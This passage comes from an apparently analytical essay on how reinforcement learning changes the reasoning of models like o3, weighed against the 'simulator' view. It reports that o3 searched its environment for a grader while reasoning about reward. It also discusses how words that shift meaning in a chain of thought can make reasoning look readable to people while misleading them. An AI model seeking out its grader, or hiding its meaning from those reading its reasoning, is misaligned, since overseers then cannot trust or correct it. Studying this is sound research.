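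The model gradually learned to combine rules, such as by replacing "bae" with "a" in a single step that never appeared in its original training text. Such combinations became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 training iterations. The starting model had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could reliably solve problems like these within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits.

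These new steps were easy to check because each one followed from rules the model already knew. But fine-tuning the model on its own successful rollouts produced many invalid shortcuts. Fine-tuning of this kind copies everything in a successful rollout, including useless steps, whereas reinforcement learning discourages steps that are more common in failed rollouts. This may be relevant to o3, whose loops became much more common after a stage that included fine-tuning, though nobody has tested the connection.

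However, learning from failures doesn't always weed out bad steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied small models that reason by writing out chess moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the correct move. On harder ones, it more often surfaced correct moves that had been absent, but also more often reinforced wrong moves.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simpler steps the model can already perform. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a ten-step solution 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, that rises to 60%. The model now regularly writes whole solutions that it almost never wrote before, although each step has only become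 more reliable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training sharpens what a model can already do well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

A model can also write new steps in language that people understand. Sullivan and Koller note that reasoning models have solved long-standing mathematical problems, and they cite mathematicians' published remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Because that proof was new, it must have contained something nobody had written before, yet mathematicians could evidently read it. The private reasoning behind such a proof may be much harder to follow than the finished version.

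### Familiar words with new meanings

Word counts and perplexity don't reliably detect a change in a word's meaning. Suppose a base model assigns "watchers" a 1% chance where it assigns "graders" 10%. Using "watchers" once instead of "graders" adds 2.3 nats to the text's total log loss, which would barely change the perplexity of a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. A rarer word such as "aggregator" would raise perplexity more, but the score wouldn't show what the word had come to mean.

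A model's next actions can help establish what a word in its reasoning means. OpenAI reports that as o3 reasoned more about "reward" during its capability training, it also searched its working environment for a grader more often. This links its use of the word to something outside the story in the prompt. In a fuller test, people would define "aggregator" from half of o3's uses, then see whether the definition helps them predict what o3 does after the other half.

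The evidence that o3 gave some familiar words new senses is good, but it comes from one model and a few tests. If separate training runs change models' language in different ways, as may have happened with Sullivan and Koller's smaller models, a list of definitions for one model won't help much with another.

### What is left of the simulator picture?

According to both *Simulators* and the later account by Marks and colleagues, the way a model writes can change without a change in its underlying model of human text. The model may still be able to write ordinary prose, as a novelist can after adopting a strange narrator.

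Several results fit this picture. Sparse changes to next-token probabilities are what we would expect if training mostly selects among things the base model could already write. In a narrow but direct example, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution, not by reshaping how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

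Shenfeld and colleagues provide broader evidence, since their models kept most of their other abilities after reinforcement learning. How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a much simpler image-recognition experiment. Fine-tuning on text from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so forgetting seems to depend more on the training text than on the training method.

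The finding that small changes leave other abilities intact is less reassuring for a model like o3, whose language has changed a lot. If greater divergence brings more forgetting, o3 may have lost some of those abilities. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with its base model to check.

Even if o3 still has an intact model of human text, that would not show that it uses this model in the ordinary way when it reasons. A reasoning model might continue a newspaper article as well as its base model does, yet use its chain of thought for calculation, in words that only the model itself needs to be able to use. Marks and colleagues leave this possibility open.

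Some critics argue that training changes how a model represents every word, as a side effect of whatever it is learning. On this view, models sound human mainly because most of their training has rewarded them for it. Others reply that a person's own sense of a word also shifts with each use, without producing a new language. But people correct each other's understanding of words through conversation, and a chain of thought may lack that correction.

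The kinds of departure put very different amounts of pressure on the simulator picture:

- Unusual frequencies put little pressure on it. Human writers have favourite words too, and a simulated character could have a much stronger habit than any real person. But if defenders allow for a character who writes "illusions illusions marinade", it becomes hard to say what text would count against them.
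- New reasoning steps put even less pressure on it. The laws of physics, to which *Simulators* compared a base model, apply to arrangements of matter that have never occurred before, and a good model of mathematical writing should likewise be able to continue a proof beyond what anyone has written.
- Changed meanings are more damaging, because much of the picture's practical value lies in letting people read a model's reasoning as they would read a person's. A sentence about an "aggregator" can look entirely human and still mislead them. o3's apparent failure to recognize its own odd words in a prompt also makes it harder to think of them as the vocabulary of a coherent character.

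A clearer test could be whether a base model can learn to predict o3's strange passages from context. A researcher could give the model the first half of a passage and measure how well it predicts the second half, excluding loops, which any base model can continue. If the model soon predicted where "vantage" and "overshadow" would appear about as well as it predicts the abbreviations in a stranger's notes, o3's style would look like an unusual document that a simulator can continue. If the odd words stayed just as hard to predict after thousands of tokens, o3 would be following patterns that its base model couldn't pick up from the text alone, and its reasoning would be much harder to explain as simulation.
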